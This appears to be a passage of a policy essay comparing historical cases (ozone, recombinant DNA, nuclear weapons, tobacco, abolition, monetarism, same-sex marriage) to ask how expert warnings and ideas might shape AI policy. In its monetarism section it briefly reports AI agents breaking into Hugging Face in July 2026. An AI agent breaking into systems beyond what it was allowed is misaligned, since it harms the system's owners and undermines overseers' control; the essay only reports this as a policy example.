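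The scientists' caution may have caused some of the alarm. Bob Neer, a Cambridge resident who later helped write local rules for private companies, told Cambridge Day that people took the voluntary pause as an admission of guilt because they assumed scientists would not accept limits on safe research. The White House commitments of July 2023 could have alarmed people about AI in the same way.

Concern about safety prompted the Asilomar meeting, but fear of outside control over their research also helped the scientists agree on rules. On the last evening, lawyers told them that they might face lawsuits and that government agencies might take over regulating their work. Fredrickson says these warnings strengthened the scientists' determination to show that they could finish what they had started.

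Haas's theory fits this case well, but the scientists had unusual advantages. They ran the laboratories that the rules would restrict, and NIH paid for most of the research, so it could withdraw funding from anyone who broke them. No large industry yet depended on the technology. The rules were also easy to loosen when the feared accidents did not happen, and NIH began to relax them substantially at the end of 1978. AI researchers who fear a catastrophe have no comparable power over the companies that build frontier models.

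### Nuclear weapons

Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb gave one of the best-known warnings that governments ignored. In June 1945 a committee of seven at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, argued that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and make international control of the weapons harder. The committee proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place first. Four senior physicists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, replied that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

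The public could not take sides because the project was secret. Experts disagreed, so officials could find respectable scientific support for what they already planned to do.

After the war the scientists could campaign openly. They helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946. They also wanted international control, but the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Historians still disagree about whether any plan could have overcome the two countries' distrust. Even if experts and much of the public in one country accept that a danger is real, a rival government must still accept the terms of an international agreement.

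Fear of radioactive fallout had more effect on policy. On 1 March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was about two and a half times as powerful as planned. Its fallout contaminated people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. That year the geneticist Alfred Sturtevant warned that fallout would cause harmful mutations. Scientists later found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth, and the chemist Linus Pauling collected thousands of scientists' signatures for a ban on testing. Other scientists, including the physicist Edward Teller, argued that the risk from fallout was tiny compared with the risk of falling behind the Soviet Union.

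The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended nuclear tests in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961. In August 1963 the three countries signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except those underground. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the protest movement much of the credit for the treaty. The historian Marc Trachtenberg emphasises a wider settlement between the Americans and the Soviets, an important part of which was keeping nuclear weapons out of West Germany's hands. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also shown leaders on both sides how close they could come to war.

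The treaty's content gives Wittner's account some support. It banned the tests that spread most of the fallout and let governments keep developing weapons through underground tests. But underground tests were also exempted because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell such tests from earthquakes. The public had worried about fallout for years before the treaty, so diplomatic changes better explain why it came in 1963.

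In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler makes the strongest case that experts influenced nuclear policy. He examines the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited defences against nuclear missiles. Around 1960, a group of American strategists and scientists, including the economist Thomas Schelling, argued that such defences could make war more likely.

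Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and a surprise attack by either would destroy 900 of the other's. The remaining 100 would be enough to deter an attack. If one country builds a shield that can stop 100 missiles, it could attack without fear of retaliation. The other then has reason to build many more missiles, or to strike before the shield is ready.

Adler argues that this group's ideas reached policy when some of its members advised or joined the Kennedy administration, and then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between scientists. Soviet leaders had at first seen nothing wrong with defending their country. When the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, argued for limits at a summit in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected the idea, but five years later the Soviet Union signed the treaty. This change is the best evidence that ideas mattered,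 because the strategists' argument stayed the same while Soviet officials gradually came to accept it.

Other explanations are hard to rule out. Missile defences were expensive and probably would not have worked well, and Soviet leaders may have feared losing a technological race. American experts were also publicly divided by 1969, with some strategists defending the system. Residents near American cities protested against missile sites planned near their homes, and the Senate came within one vote of blocking the programme. Experts devised the case for the treaty, but cost and domestic opposition made it easier for the American government to give up a weapon it had already begun to build.

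### Tobacco

Two large studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer. In the British one, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill compared lung cancer patients with other hospital patients. Only 0.3% of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 4.2% of the other men. Such studies can't show by themselves that smoking causes cancer, and the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that some people might have genes that made them more likely both to smoke and to get cancer.

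In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and other researchers answered the objection that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. For a gene to explain all of that difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to carry it, and nobody knew of any such gene. Researchers who study belief and policy rarely find an association this strong, so they find it much harder to rule out a common cause.

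The public first became alarmed in the early 1950s, when magazines publicised research linking smoking to cancer and cigarette sales fell. In January 1954 the tobacco companies placed a statement in more than 400 newspapers questioning the evidence and promising to fund research. Sales soon recovered, helped by filter cigarettes that many people thought were safer. In January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General, the government's chief public health spokesman, concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who believed smoking causes cancer rose from 44% in 1958 to 78% in 1968.

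In 1965 Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packets. The same law also protected the industry by temporarily stopping regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements, which they had been about to do. A ban on cigarette advertisements on American television and radio took effect in 1971. The Food and Drug Administration did not get broad power over tobacco products until 2009.

Historians such as Allan Brandt and Robert Proctor blame much of the delay on a deliberate campaign by the companies, whose internal documents later became public in court cases. A tobacco executive wrote in 1969, "Doubt is our product." The campaign only had to make the question seem open, not convince people that smoking was safe. Some of the same people later attacked ozone science, according to Andersen and colleagues, but with less success.

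Industry opposition was one of several obstacles to strict tobacco regulation. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, so strict rules would have directly affected a large share of voters. Tobacco was also a major crop in several states with influential members of Congress. Unlike DuPont, the cigarette companies had no obvious substitute to sell.

The 2009 tobacco law passed with the support of Philip Morris, the largest American cigarette company, while its main rivals opposed it. Critics said the law's limits on advertising would protect the market leader. Regulation became easier when an important company stopped resisting it, as with DuPont and CFCs and with Anthropic and California's SB 53. A split in the industry may therefore predict policy better than a further rise in public concern does.

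### Warnings that changed nothing

All four cases are famous, most of them because governments eventually acted. Anyone who studies only such cases will find expert warnings followed by public concern and government action, even if most warnings have no effect.

A historian who examines only the warnings that governments acted on may conclude that expert agreement matters even when it makes no difference. Suppose experts give 100 warnings and governments act on ten. Experts had broadly agreed on eight of those ten, but also on 72 of the 90 that governments did not act on. Governments therefore acted on eight of the 80 warnings with expert agreement and two of the 20 without it, which is 10% in both cases.

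The Franck committee's warning led to none of the policies the committee requested. Warnings about climate change have had mixed results, and Sunstein compares them with the ozone case. Both problems involve long-lived gases that no country can control alone. Yet in 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against the kind of climate agreement that governments later reached in Kyoto, and the United States never ratified it. Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to American officials' belief that the ozone treaty would bring the country far more than it cost, while Kyoto would cost it far more than it brought.

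False alarms are also easy to forget. The dangers that biologists feared from recombinant DNA did not appear, although the early precautions may have helped prevent them. Historians who remember mainly the warnings that proved correct will overestimate how reliable experts were and how foolish governments were to wait.

### How long policy took

The table shows when each decision was made and, in brackets, how many years after each earlier step it came. Choosing the dates requires judgement, especially for public concern, which pollsters often did not measure at the time.

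The short gaps between expert agreement and regulation are weaker evidence that agreement led to regulation than they seem, because officials often ask for an authoritative report when they are already considering action. In 1975, for example, a federal task force left the decision on CFCs to a forthcoming National Academy of Sciences report. If researchers date expert agreement from such a report, and officials were waiting for it before acting, policy will follow agreement quickly even when officials had already decided to take the problem seriously.

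| Decision | First prominent expert warning | Broad expert agreement | Wide public concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| American ban on CFC sprays, 1978 | 1974 (4) | 1976 (2) | 1975 (3) |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 1974 (13) | 1986 (1) | 1975 (12), renewed in 1985 (2) |
| Interim American rules on recombinant DNA, 1975 | 1973 (2) | 1975 (0) | 1976 (policy came 1 year earlier) |
| International control of nuclear weapons, not achieved | 1945 | Experts divided over using the bomb | 1945 |
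| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 1954 (9) | Experts still divided | 1954 (9) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | About 1960 (12) | Experts still divided | 1969 (3) |
| Warnings on American cigarette packets, 1965 | 1950 (15) | 1964 (1) | 1954 (11) |
| Broad American regulation of tobacco products, 2009 | 1950 (59) | 1964 (45) | 1954 (55) |

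## Historical cases of moral and economic ideas

Decisions about AI depend partly on value judgments, such as how much risk companies may impose on people who never agreed to it. Researchers could test whether CFCs destroy ozone by taking measurements in the stratosphere, but no measurement could settle whether slavery was wrong or how much unemployment a government should accept to control inflation. Beliefs about both still changed greatly, and so did policy. Britain's abolition of slavery, its turn to monetarist economics and the American acceptance of same-sex marriage are useful comparisons because historians disagree about how far new ideas drove each of them.

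### The campaign against British slavery

Objections to slavery were common long before anyone organised a campaign against it. The historian Christopher Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says nearly every ethical and religious tradition has described slavery as in some way "against nature", although people also found ways to justify it. Many eighteenth-century Britons who learned about the Atlantic slave trade were horrified but did nothing. Brown compares them with people today who know that killing animals for food is cruel but eat meat anyway. Similarly, in the 2026 polling on AI, most voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues.

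Brown attributes the timing of the British campaign against the slave trade to the American Revolution. Slavery benefited almost everyone in the British Empire except the people enslaved, so politicians had little reason to raise the subject. Once Britain and its colonies began to quarrel, American patriots blamed British merchants for the slave trade, and the British blamed American planters. Opposing slavery became a way for each side to claim virtue. Quakers petitioned Parliament against the trade in 1783, and in 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, founded a society in London to abolish it.

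On this account, the belief that slavery was wrong was already widespread, and the war made it politically useful. Brown thinks almost every abolitionist had other aims that mattered as much or more to them. According to Wyman-McCarthy in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, evangelicals wanted to make piety fashionable, and Thomas Clarkson, the movement's leading organiser, wanted to make his name. Brown doesn't think these motives made the abolitionists insincere, so a historian can't disprove the influence of moral ideas just by showing that the campaigners gained something.

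The movement pressured Parliament through petitions. *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023) reports that Parliament received at least 12,124 of them between 1778 and 1833. Manchester's 1788 petition had 11,000 signatures, equal to a fifth of the town's population. Many of the movement's middle-class supporters couldn't vote, so they couldn't directly remove members of Parliament (MPs) who ignored them.

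Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, 19 years after the first mass petitions. The House of Commons had voted in 1792 to end the trade gradually, but the House of Lords stalled, and the French Revolution then set off a conservative backlash that halted the campaign. Many campaigners expected slavery itself to decline without new captives, but it did not.

In 1833, about a fifth of British men over 15 signed petitions against slavery, and Parliament passed an Act to end it in most of the empire. The Act gave slave owners £20 million, about 5% of national income, and the people they had enslaved had to work as "apprentices" until 1838. Mass protest came before the Act, but so did other events that could explain its timing. A large revolt of enslaved people began in Jamaica in December 1831, and the Reform Act of 1832 gave growing industrial towns seats in Parliament.

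### Whether abolition served British interests

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), Eric Williams explained abolition economically. He argued that profits from slavery had helped to finance British industry, but that as industry grew, the sugar colonies mattered less and their trading privileges became a burden. His argument depends on the relative importance of sugar. Suppose a merchant earns £100 a year, half of it from sugar, so abolition would cost him half his income. If he builds a factory and his total income grows to £500, losing the same £50 would cost him only a tenth, and he would have much less reason to resist.

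The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain abolished the slave trade against its economic interest. British ships carried more than half of all captives taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and Britain's West Indian colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar in 1805. This evidence counts strongly against the idea that Britain gave up a failing business. But a policy can harm a country's economy overall while costing some groups very little, and those groups may be gaining power.

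Figueroa and Fouka tested whether this happened in Britain. They compared petitions from 9,134 parishes, using the locations of coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills to predict where industry would grow. Parishes that industrialised more sent more petitions. They also found that, in the 1833 votes on the terms of abolition, industrialists were more likely than other MPs to support low compensation for slave owners and better conditions for apprentices.

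Industrialists also had the least to lose from abolition. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had links to plantations, while 30% of merchants did. But income alone doesn't explain the votes. Only 7% of MPs with noble titles had links to slave ownership, yet they were no friendlier to abolition than the merchants. In speeches on all subjects, industrialists used more language about harm and fairness, and aristocrats used less. MPs' views on free trade did not explain their votes, which is evidence against part of Williams's account. Support for abolition in their constituencies did not explain them either, which is evidence against the idea that MPs were responding to voters.

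These results suggest that beliefs can change policy without many people changing their minds. If industrialists already disliked slavery, the growth of industry gave more power to people who held that belief. The same could happen in AI policy if an election or a shift of wealth between companies gave more influence to people already worried about AI risk.

The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was not inevitable, and he credits the choices of activists, writers, politicians and enslaved rebels. The historian Wyman-McCarthy writes that almost all current scholarship at least implies the same about mass opposition to slavery, but points out that MacAskill emphasises what activists chose to do, while Brown emphasises the unusual conditions after the American war. Brown thinks Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a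 different one, if Clarkson had died of smallpox at the age of six.

Brown also believes that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, because no country abolished it without Britain's example or pressure. That claim about Britain is too strong, since enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, forced abolition there in 1793. Figueroa and Fouka's findings also give reason to doubt that abolition depended entirely on a few activists. If industrialisation was strengthening a group that disliked slavery and had little stake in it, a serious challenge to slavery was likely eventually. When it came and whether it succeeded could still have depended on the war and on the campaign's organisers.

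### Britain's turn to monetarism

Economic ideas can also go unused for years. *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State* (Hall, 1993) examines British economic policy from 1970 to 1989. Officials adjusted interest rates and designed new ways to control spending largely among themselves. Changing the basic goals of policy took a public struggle, because it meant replacing what Hall calls a policy paradigm. A policy paradigm is the shared set of ideas officials use to judge what the problems are, which goals they can reach and which tools will work.

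After the Second World War, British governments based their economic policy on the work of John Maynard Keynes. When unemployment rose, they spent more or cut taxes. By the 1960s, Milton Friedman and other monetarists had argued that inflation came mainly from letting the money supply grow too fast, and that unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" that government spending could not change. British governments had little interest in these arguments while Keynesian policy seemed to work.

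In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, which Keynesian officials in the British government had not expected. They made serious forecasting errors, tried to hold down wages, and in 1976 had to ask the International Monetary Fund for help. The Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party that year, "We used to think you could just spend your way out of recession". Journalists, City firms and new research institutes began to debate alternatives, of which monetarism was the most fully developed.

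Margaret Thatcher, who became Conservative leader in 1975, believed that monetarism could help the economy. Monetarism also gave her party new arguments for the lower public spending and weaker unions it already wanted. After winning the election of May 1979, she filled the main economic committees with supporters of monetarism. The sequence fits Kingdon's account, in which a proposal exists before a problem and a political opening lead to its adoption.

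Expert agreement did not come before the change in policy. Hall reports that British economists were still overwhelmingly Keynesian, and 364 of them signed a letter in 1981 opposing the government's approach. Voters had not become monetarists either. Hall thinks the collapse of Labour's wage policy during the strikes of early 1979 probably helped Thatcher more than the appeal of monetarism did. A small group of politicians and journalists therefore got monetarism adopted as policy while most economists rejected it and most voters were concerned with other issues.

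Hall's best evidence that the idea itself mattered comes from comparing two Conservative governments. Edward Heath won the 1970 election promising to lower inflation, cut taxes and reduce the role of the state. When unemployment rose, he reversed course and spent more. Thatcher made similar promises and faced a worse recession, but she kept to her policy. In Hall's view, Heath had no economic theory to help him resist demands for more spending, while Thatcher could answer that it would not work. But she had also seen Heath's reversal end badly, and the unions were less popular by 1979. A comparison of two governments can't separate the theory's influence from these other differences.

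The conversion was also less complete than Hall suggests. Oliver and Pemberton, in *Learning and Change in Twentieth-Century British Economic Policy*, find little evidence that the Treasury or the Bank of England truly accepted monetarism. The Bank talked Thatcher out of the strict method of controlling money that many monetarists wanted. The government repeatedly missed its money supply targets and had all but abandoned them by 1985. A broader preference for low inflation, markets and a smaller role for the state did last.

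Some monetarist policy even came before monetarist belief. Labour introduced targets for the money supply in 1976, under pressure from financial markets and the IMF. Its chancellor, Denis Healey, later acknowledged that he had adopted them for political purposes, not because he accepted the theory. A historian looking only at the dates of speeches and policies might wrongly conclude that Labour's leaders had changed their minds.

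Oliver and Pemberton also show that a government can adopt a new paradigm without an election. In the Keynesian case, the decisive arguments took place among officials rather than between parties. Keynes published his *General Theory* in 1936, and most economists accepted it within a decade, but the Treasury at first adopted only the parts that suited its existing approach. During the war, the government had to manage much of the economy, and Keynesian economists came to work in its offices. In 1944 it committed itself to a "high and stable level of employment".

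In the early 1960s, by contrast, both main parties favoured economic planning for faster growth, and the Treasury gave it a serious trial. Unions, employers and other ministries resisted, and the government dropped the plan during a currency crisis in 1966. Oliver and Pemberton conclude that a new paradigm needs a powerful outside shock to replace an old one. This claim is hard to test, because if policy did not change, a historian can always say that the shock was too small. The 1966 crisis was also a shock, but it helped to defeat the new ideas.

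A deeper problem, according to *Paradigms and Paradox* (Blyth 2013), is that Hall relies on two different explanations of how people learn. In one, bad results persuade people that a theory is wrong, while in the other, people with authority decide which results count as failures. The AI agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could fit either explanation. It might have alarmed officials because of what the agents did, or because prominent researchers described it as proof that existing safeguards were inadequate.

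### Same-sex marriage in the United States

Nobody polled the British public about slavery, but Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. The table shows the last available result before each main decision.

| Date | Decision | Who decided | Support beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Federal law defines marriage as between a man and a woman | Congress and the president | 27% |
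| November 2003 | Massachusetts' highest court rules that same-sex couples may marry | State court | 35% |
| November 2004 | Eleven states ban same-sex marriage in their constitutions | Voters | 32% |
| April 2009 | Iowa and Vermont allow same-sex marriage | State court in Iowa, legislature in Vermont | 40% |
| June 2011 | New York allows it | Legislature | 53% |
| November 2012 | Maine, Maryland and Washington approve it | Voters | 50% |
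| June 2015 | Same-sex couples gain the right to marry nationwide | US Supreme Court | 60% |
| December 2022 | Federal law protects existing same-sex marriages | Congress and the president | 71% |

The figures for 2003 and 2004 are probably too low to compare directly with the others. In May 2004, 42% supported same-sex marriage when Gallup asked about it after other questions on gay rights, but in July, without those questions first, only 32% did. The low figures in the table come from polls that, like the July one, didn't ask those questions first, so mixing the two versions could make a change in the questionnaire look like a change in opinion.

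State courts began legalizing same-sex marriage before most Americans supported it, and voters in many states responded with bans. Judges could move early because they depended less on public approval than legislators did, though in 2010 Iowa voters removed three of the judges who had ruled for same-sex marriage. Legislatures and voters began to approve it more often once national support had reached about half, though opinion within each state probably mattered more to them. When the Supreme Court ruled in 2015, 37 states already allowed same-sex marriage, most because of court decisions.

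President Obama also followed public opinion. He announced his support for same-sex marriage on 9 May 2012, three days after Gallup finished a poll in which 50% of Americans supported it. Most leaders of both parties had opposed same-sex marriage while public support was rising, so Zaller's theory that the public takes cues from party leaders does not easily explain the rise.

The Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage does not seem to have changed many minds immediately. Support was 60% in May 2015 and 58% that July. It rose by 20 points in the six years before the ruling and by 11 in the eight years after. These figures are evidence against the idea that the Court led the public, although there were also fewer opponents left to persuade after 2015.

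Gallup's figures also suggest that people may change their moral views before they change what they want the law to do. In every year from 2008 to 2015, more Americans said that gay or lesbian relations were morally acceptable than supported same-sex marriage. The gap was nine points in 2009 and three in 2015. The recent decline followed the same order. Moral acceptance fell from 71% to 64% between 2022 and 2023 while support for marriage stayed at 71%, and support for marriage then fell to 65% by 2026. However, each poll has a margin of error of about four or five points, so lags this short are uncertain.

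Most of the recent decline in support for same-sex marriage is among Republicans, Fortune reports. Their support fell from 55% in 2022 to 37% in 2026, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). The law has not changed in response, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to its ruling. A constitutional right that public opinion helped to produce can survive a partial reversal of that opinion.

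National opinion can also change because older people die and younger ones reach adulthood. In 2026, 78% of Americans aged 18 to 34 supported same-sex marriage, compared with 52% of those aged 55 and over. But generational change is too slow to explain the rise in support from 40% in 2009 to 71% in 2022, so many people must have changed their minds. If a fifth of adults were replaced over those years, and support was 20% among those who died and 80% among those who reached adulthood, the national figure would rise by only 12 points.

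### Whether moral reasoning was the cause

Some philosophers and psychologists believe people changed their minds on such issues largely by reasoning about them. Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell give the most developed version of this view in *A Better Ape* (2022). They argue that people dislike treating similar cases differently. For example, a manager may think it wrong to dismiss an employee for being Catholic but acceptable to dismiss one for being gay. If he learns that gay employees do the job equally well, he has to find another relevant difference, accept that he is being inconsistent, or change his mind. Kumar and Campbell think well-informed people who can reason together tend to move towards equality.

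Others defend related views. Steven Pinker credits a general improvement in people's thinking, citing rising intelligence test scores. The psychologists Melanie Killen and Audun Dahl argue that reasoning helps people notice unequal treatment. Agnes Tam thinks British abolitionists succeeded by giving their fellow citizens compelling reasons to redefine British honour.

Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They are discussing reasoning as a direct cause, where large numbers of people improve their own beliefs by thinking. They divide the case for this effect into a general argument that reasoning is good at changing moral beliefs and a historical argument that it did so in particular episodes.

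The general argument first needs evidence that reasoning changes moral beliefs at all. Kumar and Campbell rely on experiments with trolley dilemmas, in which saving five people means killing one. In one study, participants judged pushing someone to their death and causing a death as a side effect without touching the victim. Those who read about pushing first were more likely to rate the two actions alike. Kumar and Campbell infer that people were trying to be consistent. Rehren and Blunden answer that researchers have proposed other explanations, and that we may learn little about slavery or gay rights from such unusual dilemmas.

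The effects would also have to be large enough to explain reversals, such as accepting gay marriage after opposing it. Reading about pushing first changed the average rating of the other action by only half a point on a seven-point scale. A review by Rehren found that most experiments that encouraged or discouraged reflection had no significant effect on moral judgements. But almost 80% of the studies in that review used dilemmas like the trolley ones, so if such dilemmas are too artificial to show that reasoning changes moral views, the review is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

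Small effects could still add up, as they did in Caughey and Warshaw's study of American states, but only if people reason about moral questions fairly often and the changes last. Suppose each bout of reasoning moves someone half a point. Six bouts would move her three points if every change lasted, but if half of her total shift fades before each new bout, she will never move more than one point. Rehren and Blunden know of no study that measures how often people reason morally in daily life or how long the effects last.

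The historical argument usually begins with a correlation. People gained better information about an oppressed group, or heard more arguments on its behalf, and moral views improved over the same period. Rehren and Blunden object that the argument works only if the people who gained the information or heard the arguments are the same people whose views improved. In a town of 100 people, for example, 30 might learn that gay couples make good parents, while a different 30 come to support gay marriage because their friends do. Knowledge and support would both rise by 30 percentage points, even though nobody reasoned from the new fact to the new view.

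Better information must also have come before the change in moral belief to have caused it. Rehren and Blunden say that none of the defenders they discuss has established this order. People who know members of another group tend to be less prejudiced, but they may have sought out those friends because they were already less prejudiced. Public speeches can mislead in the same way if the speakers are joining a cause that is already popular.

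Education, personality, growing prosperity or pressure to conform might make people both better informed and more tolerant. Even if learning the facts did change people's moral views, it may have done so through sympathy, guilt or anger. Studies suggest that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by changing people's feelings, and that new knowledge matters less.

Defenders can fairly reply that these standards would rule out most explanations of historical change, including ones based on emotion or economic interest. Historians cannot interview eighteenth-century petitioners at two points in time to see whether their views changed. Rehren and Blunden agree that the standard is demanding but think it is appropriate, because many of these writers also advise activists on how to achieve further progress. Their argument is a reason to distrust confident claims that better arguments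 will change public opinion about AI, though it does not support any rival explanation of past changes.

Their argument is also consistent with reasoning having an indirect effect, by persuading a few people whose views then spread through prestige, law or conformity. Clarkson, for example, turned against slavery in 1785 while researching an essay for a university competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. He had entered to win a prize, but what he learned persuaded him to devote his life to abolition. His change of mind could matter greatly because he then organised a movement. Hinton and Bengio may have had a similar influence on AI policy, even though the typical researcher's estimate of the risk barely moved.

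### Protest and practice

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, puts less faith in private reflection. She argues that societies discover better moral rules by reducing bias and trying out new ways of living. She thinks abstract principles such as the Golden Rule settled little in the American debate over slavery, because both sides accepted the rule but disagreed about how it applied. University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes her example of John Newton, a deeply religious man who took part in the slave trade without moral scruples. He looked back on it with horror only after the abolitionist movement had begun to seriously challenge the trade.

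*The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) describes the aftermath of emancipation in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as a series of experiments with free labour. People disagreed about what the experiments were testing. A Jamaican planter might have called emancipation a failure if his former workers left to farm their own land, while the workers would have seen leaving as freedom. Anderson argues that freed people helped change what others understood by freedom when they contested the terms of their work.

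On Anderson's view, policy can change before belief does, because people's experience of a new law can change their minds. Same-sex marriage may be an example. Americans could see same-sex couples marry in Massachusetts from 2004, years before most other states allowed it, and support later rose. But Gallup's national figures can't show how much of the rise came from seeing those marriages. Anderson's explanation needs the same evidence about timing and common causes that Rehren and Blunden demand from defenders of moral reasoning.

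Protest by those affected can't be necessary for all moral change either, since many countries have laws to protect animals and young children, who cannot campaign for themselves. Hill and Sevilla, in *Attempt at understanding the role of moral philosophy in moral progress*, suggest that Ruth Harrison's 1964 book on factory farming, which mostly reported facts, inspired both legislation and the philosopher Peter Singer's later arguments for animal liberation. They spent only about eight hours on their research and call their evidence weak, but the case shows how facts, arguments and laws can develop together.

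Trying a policy could settle some disputes about AI. California's SB 53 will help show whether companies can publish their safety practices and still release competitive models. But experience is a poor way to learn about the largest risks. Jamaica could change its labour laws if they worked badly, whereas a society could not correct its AI policy after a catastrophe that killed everyone.
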